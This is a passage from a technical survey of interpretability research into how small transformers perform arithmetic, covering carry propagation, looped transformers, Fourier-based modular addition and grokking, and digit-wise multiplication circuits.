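T = x₄/2 + x₃/4 + x₂/8 + x₁/16 + x₀/32

The highest column that isn't U outweighs all the columns below it combined, so T is positive exactly when there is a carry. In 55555+44446, only x₀ is nonzero and T is 1/32. If all five columns were U, T would be 0. A step function with its threshold between 0 and 1/32 gives the right carry in both cases. For 13 digits, the smallest positive T is 1/8192, so the threshold would have to be much more precise.

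Selection and fixed weights are both consistent with a combiner that acts as a step function. We could distinguish them by measuring the carry signal while moving its source further to the right. The signal should keep roughly the same strength if the model uses selection, but halve with each additional column of 9s if it uses fixed weights.

Quirke and colleagues have not proved that any head selects the deciding digit. They also found the source of the carry hard to probe in models that handle many digits. One likely reason is that random questions rarely contain a distant source, so training a probe to detect one would require specially constructed questions.

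### Applying one block many times

Quirke and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of digits. A looped transformer, also called a universal transformer, instead applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can use more passes for longer numbers without adding parameters. If each pass moves a carry by one column, the model needs about as many passes as there are digits.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, describe such a method for binary addition. Each pass compares the partial sum with the current carries. Exclusive or (XOR) gives the new partial sum, and AND finds the columns where both have a 1. These produce new carries, which move one column to the left. For 111+001=1000, or 7+1=8, the method takes four passes:

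| Pass | Partial sum | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0111 | 0001 |
| 1 | 0110 | 0010 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 3 | 0000 | 1000 |
| 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

This program needs n+1 passes for n digits. Fan and colleagues trained a looped transformer on sums of fewer than 20 binary digits, written with the highest digit first. The model received the question again at every pass and predicted the whole answer at once. It was still almost perfectly accurate on sums about 10 digits longer than those in training, while an ordinary transformer of comparable depth failed.

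The researchers supplied some of the structure by telling the model during training how many passes to make for each question. The main tests used the same rule, though stopping at the most confident answer also worked well. The model made n passes, one fewer than the written program, so it can't have been an exact copy of that program. High accuracy on longer sums doesn't by itself show that each pass moves the carry by one column.

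More direct evidence of such movement comes from related tasks. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) studies looped transformers that combine a sequence of elements from left to right, which has the same chained structure as resolving carries. In successful runs with one pass per position, the boundary of the correctly solved part advanced at a constant speed. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, it moved about one position per pass, but models trained from scratch learned this task in only 8 of 22 random starts. After further training with fewer passes, all four models tested moved the boundary two positions per pass.

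Results for addition also vary between runs. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compares looped and fixed-depth models on binary addition. All the fixed-depth models degraded sharply beyond the training lengths. Some looped models stayed accurate on much longer sums, while others collapsed just beyond the training range. The standard deviation between runs was 0.122 for models with one pass per digit, compared with 0.005 for a 60-layer transformer.

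Small errors can build up when a network is applied repeatedly to its own output. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, avoided this with a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell updates according to its neighbours. The automaton has 321 learned parameters and multiplies binary numbers, passing each carry one cell per step. Wei trained it on the correct result of each step and rounded every cell to a whole number after each update. It learned from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and got every test question right at up to 4,096 bits. Small transformers trained the same way also learned the single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it. Wei attributes this to the softmax, whose attention weights change as the grid grows.

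The best results on long inputs for a tiny universal transformer come from a task without long carries. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 924 parameters to evaluate bracketed arithmetic expressions modulo 10, such as ((2+3)*4). Each pass evaluates all the innermost brackets at the deepest level and replaces them with their results. After training on expressions one or two levels deep, the model got every test question right at depths from 3 to 30, on expressions of up to 18,085 tokens. A standard looped transformer with learned position vectors, trained on the same data, fell from 100% accuracy at depth 2 to 10% at depth 3, which is no better than guessing.

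The model relies on several hand-designed parts. The question must include every bracket. A fixed procedure counts the brackets, selects the deepest ones with a hard maximum and restricts attention to one subexpression at a time. The value matrix is fixed as the identity, so attention copies tokens without changing them. The model stops when no brackets remain. The network learns which tokens count as brackets, how to route tokens within a subexpression and how to evaluate a single operation.

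Ito and colleagues state that their model does not directly support long addition with carries. Someone could write the carry as a Boolean formula, for which they have a similar 280-parameter model. If g means that a column carries by itself, p that it sums to 9, and c that a carry arrives from the right, the carry out is

g OR (p AND c)

When the carry formula is written with full brackets, each column adds two levels of nesting, so the model should resolve the carry in two passes per column. But whoever wrote the formula would already have paired the digits, computed their states and laid out the carry's path, so the network would only have to evaluate the formula.

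To add long numbers, a model must find the right digits as well as repeat a computation. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that pass a state from each token to the next. After training on strings of at most 40 bits, some of them could tell with perfect accuracy whether a 256-bit string contained an odd number of 1s. On addition, all the models were perfect at the training lengths of up to eight digits, but at 32 digits they predicted only 15% to 17% of answer tokens correctly, even when given the correct earlier tokens. A model that computed every digit sum correctly but ignored all carries would still get about half the digits right, so carry errors alone can't explain such a low score. These models had probably lost track of which digits belong together.

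## Modular addition when each number is a single token

In modular addition, the operands a and b are each a single token from 0 to p−1, and the answer is the remainder when a+b is divided by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10+5 gives 3. There is no need to find the right columns or pass carries between them, as there is when adding long numbers digit by digit. The digit sum of a single column in long addition is modular addition with p = 10.

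The model receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. For addition modulo p, it could memorise the answer to every pair in a table of p² entries. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, on a random 30% of them. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, the model also answered nearly all the remaining pairs correctly. A memorised table can't explain this. Even if a+b and b+a shared an entry, the table would cover only about 30% of the remaining pairs, those whose reversed versions were in the training set.

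### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the model places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation. For a whole-number frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and its embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding p to a number adds k full turns to its angle, so a+b and a+b−p are the same point on the circle, and the model needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo p.

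Two identities give the angle of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Both contain products of a term in a and a term in b, so an attention head with fixed weights can't produce them alone. Once the model has these two values, the final matrix can score each candidate answer c with a linear operation:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

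The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 5+4 modulo 7, which is 2. For k = 1, the cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The identities give 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which are the cosine and sine for 2. The candidates then score as follows:

| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
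| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the margin is small when p is large. For p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong one 0.998. Different wrong answers score close to the right one at different frequencies, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main model, weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

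### Removing one frequency at a time

A Fourier transform breaks a list of values into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embeddings, only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were of any size, and later parts of the model used just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these, accounted for almost all of the matrix that leads from the MLP's neurons to the scores. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, the MLP's output was mainly

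44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are.

The ablations tested whether the model needs these waves. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Larger ablations gave these results:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
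| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the model does worse than guessing. The improvement in the second and third rows suggests that everything outside the key frequencies is residue that slightly interferes with the answer.

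These ablations show that the answer passes through a few waves in a+b, but not which part of the network multiplies the waves in a by the waves in b. Nanda and colleagues attributed the products to attention and the MLP together. They found products of sines and cosines in two of the four heads. Similar expressions at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in each of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons.

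The waves also appear in other setups. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image-generating model that receives numbers as pictures, and *Assign and Add* (2026) describes a transformer that feeds the values of variables into a circuit of this kind.

### Why the right answers come late

The model of Nanda and colleagues is an example of grokking. It fitted its training pairs early, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs and then rose abruptly. To see what was changing in the meantime, they tracked two losses. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

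| Phase | Epochs | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, test loss stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply |

In the first phase, the model answers the training pairs without the key frequencies. During the second, it comes to rely on these frequencies even for pairs it has already memorised, although its test results barely change. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised solution still overwhelms the general solution on unseen pairs. Test accuracy rises only when the memorised part shrinks, so the sudden jump comes after the model has built most of the circuit.

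Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights. The wave solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one, so weight decay favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a generalising circuit and a memorising one. Researchers can't use the two measures to forecast the jump, though, because computing either one requires knowing the final frequencies.

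It is less clear whether weight decay is strictly necessary. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation. But *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports that, on addition modulo 97, networks trained without weight decay overfitted for a long time and then generalised slowly. With weight decay, every run generalised within 6,000 steps, and at the stronger of two settings there was no marked delay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that weight decay acts as a threshold for forming the Fourier structure. These findings conflict only if the networks that generalised without weight decay also formed that structure, which can't be determined from accuracy curves.

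Which frequencies the network uses depends on its random starting weights. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved for a simplified network that the frequencies compete within each neuron until one dominates. The dominant frequency is the one that starts with the greatest strength and the best match between the neuron's input and output phases.

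### The pizza: reading the midpoint

Zhong and colleagues call the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock. Their own models with constant attention, described earlier, use a method they call the pizza, in which the MLP works out the answer from the midpoint of the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, but the factor in front may be negative, in which case the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, since a half turn becomes a full one. An MLP can double an angle approximately with absolute values, each of which takes two ReLUs:

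|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The approximation is exact at 0°, 45° and 90° and off by at most 0.17 in between. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock's score lacks the first factor, which weakens the signal when a and b lie nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints for 1+7 and 2+8 are both at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. Other frequencies help with such pairs. For 0+3 modulo 7, the factor is 0.22 at k = 1 but 0.90 at k = 2.

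### Tests for telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a model with constant attention and one with ordinary attention:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a score of a small change to the embedding of a with the effect of the same change to the embedding of b. If the model uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two effects are identical. Constant attention makes this almost inevitable, so high gradient symmetricity is weak evidence about what the MLP does next.

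Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a−b. A value near 0 means that the difference almost completely determines the score, as expected from the pizza algorithm's extra factor.

For the third test, Zhong and colleagues kept only a few circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention model got 32.8% of the answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. This is the strongest evidence of the three because the model fails on the pairs that the pizza method handles badly.

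Zhong and colleagues then blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. By these measures, networks with a low proportion of ordinary attention mostly used the pizza method, and those with a high proportion mostly used the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. But the comparison included only networks whose embeddings were almost perfectly circular. These made up 34% of the successful one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the methods those networks used for later study.

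### How many neurons combine

The absolute-value formula simplifies what an MLP does with hundreds of neurons. He et al. trained a network with no attention on addition modulo 23, feeding the sum of the two embeddings to 512 ReLU neurons. After training, each neuron had a single frequency w and a phase φ. Its input was proportional to cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ), and its effect on the score of c was proportional to cos(wc+2φ). The phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle.

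The reason for this arrangement is easiest to see if each neuron squares its input, a simplification that He and colleagues also use in their theory. Averaging over all phases then gives

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the pizza's score with its first factor squared. Any single neuron also adds large unwanted terms, but these depend on φ and cancel when the phases are evenly spread. He and colleagues compare the process to a majority vote. Multiplying out the expression gives

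½·cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b−c))

Summed over all frequencies, this favours the right answer but also boosts 2a and 2b by half as much each. For 5+4 modulo 7, the next-highest answers are 3 and 1. This fits their description of the output as a "flawed indicator" of the correct sum.

### What the geometry leaves of the distinction

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks with ordinary attention begin like pizzas too. Suppose the input to each neuron has the form

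cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, all the neurons' inputs at that frequency depend on just two coordinates, those of the summed embeddings. The p² pairs fill a disc when plotted in these coordinates. If the two phases are independent, the inputs depend on four coordinates, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A clock would place all the pairs on a circle before the MLP acts, but neurons of this form cannot do that.

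To find out which shape occurs, they trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59. Two types had attention, one constant and one ordinary. The other two were plain MLPs, one taking the sum of the embeddings as input and the other taking the two embeddings side by side. In the first three types, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were equal or close together, a sign of matching phases. Only the side-by-side MLP produced a torus. On a statistical measure of the difference between network types in how their neurons' peaks were distributed, the two attention types were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, and each was 0.17 to 0.21 from the side-by-side MLP. In one of the clock models that Zhong and colleagues had published, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to one frequency's neurons, as they should if the shape is a disc.

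This is good evidence against two separate algorithms, but the two attention types still differ somewhat. They were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves label a very strong difference, and 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. Individual networks overlap, so neither test can classify every one, but the gradient result doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that the two types are very close under all metrics. They also found that with ordinary attention a few first-layer neurons receive a wave in a+b before any ReLU has acted, so attention does some of the multiplying in these models, though the MLP does most of it.

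The products that Nanda and colleagues found in their neurons are compatible with this account, because the researchers fitted the neurons' outputs, and a ReLU applied to a sum of two waves creates products. The products they found in two attention heads are harder to explain this way, although they also trained under different conditions, with 30% of the pairs instead of 90% and much stronger weight decay. The clock still describes the final scores well, and the disc describes what attention passes to the MLP in nearly all the networks examined.

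McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe what the two accounts have in common. Each neuron is active only for sums near its peak on the circle, which narrows the possible answers to a set. Neurons at other frequencies give other sets, and only the right answer is in all of them. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. When the modulus was 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66, for which the sets are exact remainder classes. But they usually learned only one such frequency, alongside others that give approximate classes.

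McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Trained networks followed this trend, except for a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned every frequency. The researchers do not know why adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number of frequencies so much.

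### Multiplication modulo a prime

Multiplication modulo a prime turns into addition if one relabels the numbers. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 5 equals 3⁵, so multiplying them adds the exponents and gives 3⁷. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, and the answer is 3.

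In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found this relabelling in a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier studies had reported that such models use all frequencies, which suggested a different and messier method. Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent before applying the Fourier transform, and four frequencies stood out. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons had a single dominant frequency, compared with none in the usual order. About 80% of the random starts gave the same kind of solution. The result also shows that a circuit can look like noise when its inputs are listed in the wrong order.

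### When some numbers have no inverse

Nguyen left out zero because it isn't a power of any other number. When the modulus is composite, many nonzero numbers also lack a multiplicative inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4·3 and 14·3 both equal 12, so multiplying by 3 can't be undone. Even without zero, then, the numbers don't form a group under multiplication, because every element of a group must have an inverse. This matters because the final scoring step uses inverses. In modular addition, the model scores c by combining a+b with −c and checking whether the result is 0.

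*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan et al., 2026) proposes that the model sorts the numbers into classes, or strata, each of which behaves like a group. Each class contains all the numbers with the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 6, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. This works for any modulus that isn't divisible by a square greater than 1.

Modulo 15, the class of 3 is {3, 6, 9, 12}. Multiplying any member by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 acts as 1 within the class. The successive powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6, so the class fits on a circle with 6 at 0°, 3 at 90°, 9 at 180° and 12 at 270°. The number 4 isn't on the circle, but 4·6 = 24, which is 9 modulo 15, so multiplying a member of the class by 4 is a half turn, which takes 3 to 12. Multiplying by 14 is also a half turn, so 4·3 and 14·3 are both 12 modulo 15. To score 12 as the answer, the model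 can use the local inverse of 12, which is 3 because 12·3 = 36, or 6 modulo 15. Then 4·3·3 also gives 6, the local equivalent of 1.

In Chen and colleagues' account, the network first directs the product to the right class and then uses waves within that class. Their main model multiplies modulo 165, which has eight classes. The table gives results for seven of them, omitting the class that contains only 0:

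| Common divisor with 165 | Numbers in class | Key frequencies | Embedding variance explained | Score variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | – | – | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | – | – | 99.4% |

The embeddings of a class also occupy fewer dimensions than the embeddings of random sets of numbers of the same size. One attention head's pattern of weights follows the class boundaries, while the patterns of the other three heads vary within classes.

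The embedding evidence is strong for the larger classes, where a few of the many frequencies explain nearly everything. The evidence for the scores is weaker. The fit is poorest for numbers that share no factor with 165, even though these form a group and the established method should apply to them directly. Each fit also compares only candidates within the right class, so it doesn't test whether the model finds that class. Chen and colleagues state that all their evidence is correlational.

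A network that multiplied separately modulo 3, 5 and 11 and combined the results would produce much the same pattern, because its embeddings would also group the numbers by their common divisors with 165. This method would also fit Chen and colleagues' finding that the larger classes reuse the frequencies of smaller ones. Patching could test the idea of a routing head. Replacing that head's output with its output from a question whose answer lies in another class should move the prediction to that class if the idea is right.

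### Comparing two numbers takes a threshold

The carry unit described earlier can also add two numbers modulo p, with p in place of 10, if the embeddings place the numbers in order along a line, so waves are not the only solution. Their advantage grows with the number of terms. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that two neurons that use a sine instead of a ReLU can add any fixed number of terms modulo p. A ReLU network without bias terms needs at least (m−p)/(p+2) neurons for m terms. For two terms this bound is negative, so it places no limit on how small the ReLU network can be.

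Waves are poorly suited to deciding which of two numbers is larger. On a circle for the numbers 0 to 99, 0 and 99 can be neighbours, even though they are the furthest apart in size. A one-layer transformer trained on two-digit subtraction illustrates an alternative. In an example such as 46−16=+30, each number is one token, and the model must predict the sign of the answer before its size.

At "=", one head fetches the first operand and another the second. Two further heads each give most of their weight to one operand. The heads write the two numbers with opposite slopes, so the input to many MLP neurons is roughly a straight-line function of a−b. For one neuron it is

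−0.024·(a−b) + 0.126

This is positive only when a−b is below 5.25, and it grows as a−b decreases. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the neuron raises the score for minus and lowers the score for plus only when its input is positive. Fixed bias terms make plus the default, with a score of 18.6 against 6.2 for minus. Setting the embeddings of both operands to zero gives 50.5% accuracy on the sign, which is exactly the share of questions where a is at least as large as b.

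Ablation supports this account. Keeping only the 270 neurons with an appreciable slope left accuracy at 98.5%, and removing them reduced it to 12.7%. Always answering plus would score 50.5%, so removing these neurons did more than remove the comparison. A better test replaced the input of every neuron with its straight-line fit, and accuracy was still 97.9%. Many neurons also contain waves, which probably help predict the number that follows the sign.

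### Is this lookup?

All these models perform pair lookup as defined earlier, but the model of Nanda and colleagues retrieves stored answers only during its first phase, when it has memorised its training pairs. The trained model looks up each number's embedding, which at five frequencies takes only ten values per number, or 1,130 in all, compared with 12,769 values to store every answer. It then calculates the sum. The ablations are consistent with this, since removing a frequency weakens the scores for every pair, not just one.

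The sign model stores even less, since it computes its answer mostly from a slope and a threshold. Multiplication modulo 165 comes closest to lookup, if Chen and colleagues are right that the network first picks one of eight classes and then uses the class to choose a circle for the calculation.

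## Multiplication: storing digit pairs early and fetching them later

In modular multiplication each number is one token, so one pair lookup is enough. When a model multiplies digit by digit, a single answer digit can depend on many pairs. Number the digits of both operands from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. The partial product aᵢ·bⱼ belongs in column i+j, and the answer follows from

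column sum: sₖ = sum of aᵢ·bⱼ over all i + j = k

running value: ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

answer digit: cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

carry out: rₖ = ĉₖ/10, rounded down

with r₋₁ = 0. For 12×34=408:

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2·4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2·3 + 1·4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1·3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

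Carries make digit k of a product depend on every partial product with i+j at most k, where i and j are the positions of the two digits multiplied, counting from zero at the units digit. With four-digit operands, that is one partial product for the units digit, ten for the thousands digit and all sixteen for the two highest digits. Digit k of a sum depends on only k+1 digit pairs.

Multiplication also produces larger carries than addition. In 99×99 the tens column carries 17, and with four-digit operands a carry can reach 35, so the three carry states of addition are not enough. A column with sum s turns an incoming carry r into (s+r)/10, rounded down. Once r can take ten or more values, any two different column sums give different outgoing carries for at least one r, so the model can't reduce the columns to a few types and discard their sums.

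*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) explains part of the difference between addition and multiplication through sensitivity, the number of input digits whose change would alter a given output digit. For addition, average sensitivity grows very slowly with the length of the numbers, which makes it easier for a transformer to compute the answer digits in parallel. Multiplication lacks this advantage, although transformers can in principle express both operations.

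Wei objects that the long-range dependencies come from writing the digits in a line. On a grid with aᵢ·bⱼ in cell (i, j), the partial products can move diagonally into their columns and the carries can move one cell at a time, so every step involves only neighbouring cells. That is correct, but the grid already contains the partial products, whereas a transformer that reads a line of digits has to find and multiply the pairs itself.

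### Multiplying by a single digit

The simplest case has only one partial product per column. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer models to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. They divided the task into multiplying a digit pair (Base Multiply), computing the carry from the column to the right (Carry), adding that carry (Use Carry), and adding a carry that causes a further carry (Use Carry and Further Carry, or UCFC).

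The attention maps show the same staircase as in addition, with three heads that attend to tokens one position apart. The staircase runs only across the longer number, because every column uses the same multiplier. When the model writes the highest digit first, one head fetches the digit in the current column and the other two fetch digits from the columns to its right.

A three-column window limits a model more in multiplication than in addition. If the multiplier is d, the incoming carry is at most d−1, and it changes the outgoing carry only if the column's product ends in a high enough digit. For d = 9, the product must end in 2 or more, which happens for eight of the ten possible digits in the column. Averaged over all ten multipliers, the outgoing carry depends on the lower columns in 28% of cases, compared with 10% in addition. This fits the results of the 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues,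 in which three-head models that wrote the highest digit first got 89.8% of these products right, compared with 99.9% of sums.

The 2024 models had low loss when the multiplier was 0 or 1 and high loss on problems with cascading carries, such as 47134×9=424206. By the same reasoning, 2 and 5 should also be easy, because with those multipliers an incoming carry never changes the outgoing one. Sorting the errors by multiplier would be a simple test of the three-column explanation.

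Writing the units first raised accuracy to 99.8%. In models that do this, one head attends mainly to answer digits already written. Suppose a column has product p and the model has just written its answer digit, c. The carry into that column was (c − p) mod 10, because a carry can't exceed 8. Adding this carry to p gives the column's total, and the tens digit of that total is the carry out. In the tens column of 47134×9, p is 27 and c is 0, so the incoming carry was 3 and the total is 30, which carries 3. One product and one written digit are therefore enough to find the next carry without working through the lower columns again.

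### What the head ablations show

In the 2026 study, Qiu and colleagues replaced the output of each head in a units-first model with its mean. They measured the loss separately on questions for three of the sub-tasks:

| Head removed | Base Multiply | Carry | UCFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

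They conclude that head 2 is the key head for multiplying, head 0 for carrying and head 1 for cascades, and they call the other effects minor. Each column does have one dominant head, but not all the other effects are minor. A loss of 1.258 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right digit fell from almost 1 to 0.28.

The bottom row is also hard to explain if each head has a strictly separate job. Every answer digit needs the product of its own column, whether or not there is a carry. If head 2 were the only source of that product, removing it should do about as much damage on carry questions as on plain ones, but the damage is four to five times smaller on carry questions. The other heads probably supply some of the same information, so "head 2 multiplies" is better read as describing its largest role.

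With a longer multiplier, the one-layer models failed where partial products overlap. Qiu and colleagues tried five-digit multipliers in which only the first and last digits could be nonzero, so the two rows of long multiplication overlap only in columns 4 and 5. When the model wrote the units digit first, it got the digits in those columns right 34% and 43% of the time, and every other digit at least 96% of the time. It could compute each row but not add the rows together. A one-layer model has only one MLP after attention, and that MLP would have to multiply several pairs, add the results and reduce the total to one digit in the same pass.

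### Two layers: store, then fetch

Bai and colleagues studied a two-layer model, with four heads per layer, that multiplies two four-digit numbers. They trained it on problems with the intermediate steps written out, then gradually removed those steps. The trained model answered all 1,000 test questions correctly. Both operands and the answer start with the units digit, so 12×34 becomes 2100*4300, then some delimiter symbols, then 80400000.

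The attention maps suggest that the two layers do different jobs. At a given position, a first-layer head attends to one digit of each operand and stores the result in that position's residual stream. Bai and colleagues call this caching. When the model predicts an answer digit, the second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. V-composition links the two layers. The attention links form a tree, with the answer digit at the root, the storage positions in the middle and the operand digits as the leaves.

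Take c₂, the hundreds digit. The model predicts it at the position of c₁, so by then it has written c₀ and c₁. The digit depends on six pairs, and a position can hold a pair only if both digits have already appeared:

| Pair | Product in 12×34 | Earliest position that can store it | Weight in ĉ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₂, b₀ | 0·4 = 0 | b₀ | 1 |
| a₁, b₁ | 1·3 = 3 | b₁ | 1 |
| a₀, b₂ | 2·0 = 0 | b₂ | 1 |
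| a₁, b₀ | 1·4 = 4 | b₀ | 1/10 |
| a₀, b₁ | 2·3 = 6 | b₁ | 1/10 |
| a₀, b₀ | 2·4 = 8 | b₀ | 1/100 |

None of the six pairs can be stored in the first operand, because b₀ comes later. Three could be stored at b₀ if three heads each stored one. Pairs not stored there have plenty of later positions available, including the delimiters and the answer digits written so far.

The weights in the last column follow from the definition of the running value. Multiplying the products by their weights and adding them gives 4.08. Subtracting the digits already written, c₁/10 + c₀/100 = 0.08, leaves exactly 4, which is ĉ₂. The same works for every column:

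ĉₖ = sₖ + sₖ₋₁/10 + sₖ₋₂/100 + … − cₖ₋₁/10 − cₖ₋₂/100 − …

Once the products exist as numbers, the running value is a weighted sum, which attention can compute without rounding down. The second MLP would only have to take the last digit of the result. Two layers can therefore be enough when the units come first, but this doesn't show that the trained model uses these weights.

The formula ĉₖ = sₖ + (ĉₖ₋₁ − cₖ₋₁)/10 needs only one earlier running value. But a two-layer model that first forms ĉₖ₋₁ in its second layer has no third layer to fetch it for the next digit. It has to collect the lower pairs again for each answer digit, much as the one-layer addition model fetches the same pair several times.

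### Nested clusters and a pentagonal prism

To look for the Minkowski sum described earlier, Bai and colleagues applied PCA to the outputs of individual heads. The plots show the expected nested clusters, and the points within each cluster form a smaller copy of the overall shape. This repetition is good evidence that the head's output preserves both digits. It is also good evidence that the head's attention weights vary little from one digit pair to the next, since larger changes would distort the smaller copies.

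The model's representations of the ten digits form a pentagonal prism. Bai and colleagues described each digit n with Fourier features of three frequencies. At k = 1, the digits go around a circle in order. At k = 2, they go around twice, so n and n+5 land on the same corner of a pentagon. At k = 5, the feature is +1 for even digits and −1 for odd ones. Together, the k = 2 and k = 5 features place the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another directly opposite, with 0 facing 5, 6 facing 1, 2 facing 7, 8 facing 3 and 4 facing 9. Kruthoff's addition model had a similar pentagon.

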